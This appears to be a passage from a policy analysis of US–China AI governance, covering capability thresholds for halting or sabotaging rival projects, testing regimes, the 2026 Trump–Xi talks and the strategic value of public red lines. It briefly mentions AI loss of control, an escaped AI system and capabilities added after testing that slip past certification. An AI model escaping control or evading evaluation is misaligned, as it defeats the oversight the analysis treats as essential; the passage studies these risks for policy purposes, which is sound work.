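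An assessor would narrow the range if a law required development to halt based on its findings. If the trigger were 60 and the assessor's error 5 points, development would stop by 65 at the latest, so a rival would face a range of 25 points instead of 50. Combining the law and the assessor has an advantage over using either alone, because the legislature would choose how much risk to accept and the testers would only measure it, the division of labour that Starr wanted for nuclear power.

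However, testers may miss abilities that a model gains after they test it. MIRI points out that developers can extend a model's abilities considerably after training by refining it further or connecting it to better tools. If that adds 10 points, a model that testers correctly placed at 55 crosses the trigger while its certificate is still valid. Repeating the tests after every major change would help, though it would take some time.

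Nuclear inspectors had an easier task than AI inspectors would. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors enforced a 1987 treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement that would reveal an AI system's harmful behaviour before it happened. Researchers who study the inner workings of models hope to provide one, but experts do not yet accept their results as conclusive.

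Access to models and information is the other weak point. CNAS expected that American companies would not voluntarily share enough information as the disadvantages of openness grew. A British institute that depends on those companies for its models has the same problem, and even if the institute gets access, Beijing may not trust tests by a close American ally.

### A shared scientific report

A report that both sides help to write might avoid that suspicion. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises the evidence on what AI can do and what could go wrong, but it doesn't recommend policies or name a level at which anyone should stop. According to Time, China and Britain backed the second edition, published in February 2026, but the United States declined to.

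Shared evidence could move thresholds closer together even without a law. Suppose half of each actor's distance from the middle threshold of 60 comes from a different estimate of the danger and half from a different tolerance for it. If all five accepted the same estimates, their thresholds would move from 40, 55, 60, 75 and 90 to 50, 57.5, 60, 67.5 and 75. The range would fall from 50 points to 25, whoever made the decision. If everyone except the president accepted them, the thresholds would still range from 50 to 90.

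The evidence also tends to come late. An earlier edition, quoted in another analysis by the California State Assembly, warned that acting on limited evidence might prove unnecessary, while waiting for more "could leave society unprepared". Officials who want to act now and those who want to wait can both cite that passage, because it describes the trade-off without resolving it. The report is most useful to a foreign analyst as a source of shared definitions. If Chinese and American officials both used its definition of loss of control, each could at least tell what the other claimed to fear.

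### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

These options cover only a state's decision to halt its own project. A government won't publish the point at which it would order covert sabotage, so a statute or a domestic agency wouldn't reduce a rival's uncertainty about sabotage. Domestic law would also be a weak signal from China, where the party could override a statute or a regulator. An agreement between the two governments could deal with both problems. If each promised to halt its own project at 60 and not to sabotage the other's below 60, the range for a domestic halt would be 40 to 60 and the range for sabotage would be 60 to 90.

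The 2026 contacts have not come close to that. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). By Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI, even though Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The leaders then agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Amodei welcomed the channel and calls it an incident reporting hotline.

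That month, the White House announced the channel and the new name for AI, while The Business Times contrasted Xi's appeal for human control with Trump's resistance to curbs.

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that the countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that they had discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting. In its account, China again spoke of keeping AI "always under human control".

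The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

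Bessent may have been describing a real understanding that the diplomats hadn't yet written down. But that understanding would cover how armies use AI and leave both countries free to train any model they liked. China's wording is broad enough to cover training, but it sets no limit. A rival's range after Shenzhen is therefore still 40 to 90. The talks do show that Trump will discuss the subject with Xi, which his public remarks in September had made doubtful.

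The incident channel is the most useful result so far, because it could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI for an attack. RAND's players had wanted such a back channel. But it helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The first serious test will be whether a government reports an embarrassing incident that the other side hasn't already discovered.

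Agreed limits would need a way to check compliance, and MIRI suggests lines that inspectors could monitor, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in datacentres. These lines come well before any dangerous capability, so both countries would give up some of AI's benefits. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits, partly because AI can change faster than diplomats can negotiate. They would start with confidence-building measures, which aim at openness rather than reductions. Lifland thinks this approach is far too slow. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown.

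### Whether a clear line is worth having

A published line may invite a rival to go right up to it. Suppose a rival gains one unit for every point of capability it reaches and ends up with nothing if sabotaged. If it knows that sabotage will come at 65, it stops just short and gains nearly 65. If it knows only that the limit is somewhere between 40 and 90, with every level equally likely, its expected gain from going to a level x in that range is

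x(90 − x)/50.

That is highest at 45, so the rival stops 20 points earlier than it would if it knew the threshold. If the rival also lost 10 units or more from sabotage, it would stop at 40.

Governments often prefer this kind of uncertainty. Fujimoto and Benz quote the historians Lawrence Freedman and Jeffrey Michaels, who observe that governments tend to avoid speculating, except in crises, about when they might use nuclear weapons. MIRI gives Taiwan as an example. The United States doesn't commit to fighting for the island, but the threat that it might may still help deter an invasion.

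The result changes if the rival wants one large prize. Suppose superintelligence arrives at 85 and is worth 1,000 units. If the rival doesn't know the threshold for sabotage, it has a 10% chance of reaching superintelligence first, worth 100 units on average, so it gambles. If it believes the threshold is 65, it sees no chance of success and stops. Ambiguity works better when the rival only wants somewhat stronger AI, but MAIM is meant for a rival racing for a decisive advantage, and a clear threshold deters that rival better.

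A state can discourage a rival from approaching its real threshold by announcing a lower one. If it would act at 65, it could announce 55 and leave itself room to find out what the rival is doing. But the rival may then move past 55 in small steps to see what happens, and if the state does nothing, the rival learns to ignore the next line too. Publishing a domestic limit is also risky, because a rival that knows the United States will stop at 60 can win by reaching 61, unless the United States will stop only if the rival does too.

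Taiwan is also a less encouraging precedent than it looks, because everyone would recognise an invasion and everyone knows, as with nuclear use, that the president would decide how to respond. With AI, even the state's own officials may not know who would decide. A leader who keeps a limit secret can reveal it privately in a crisis, but a government can't do that if it has never settled whose estimate counts.
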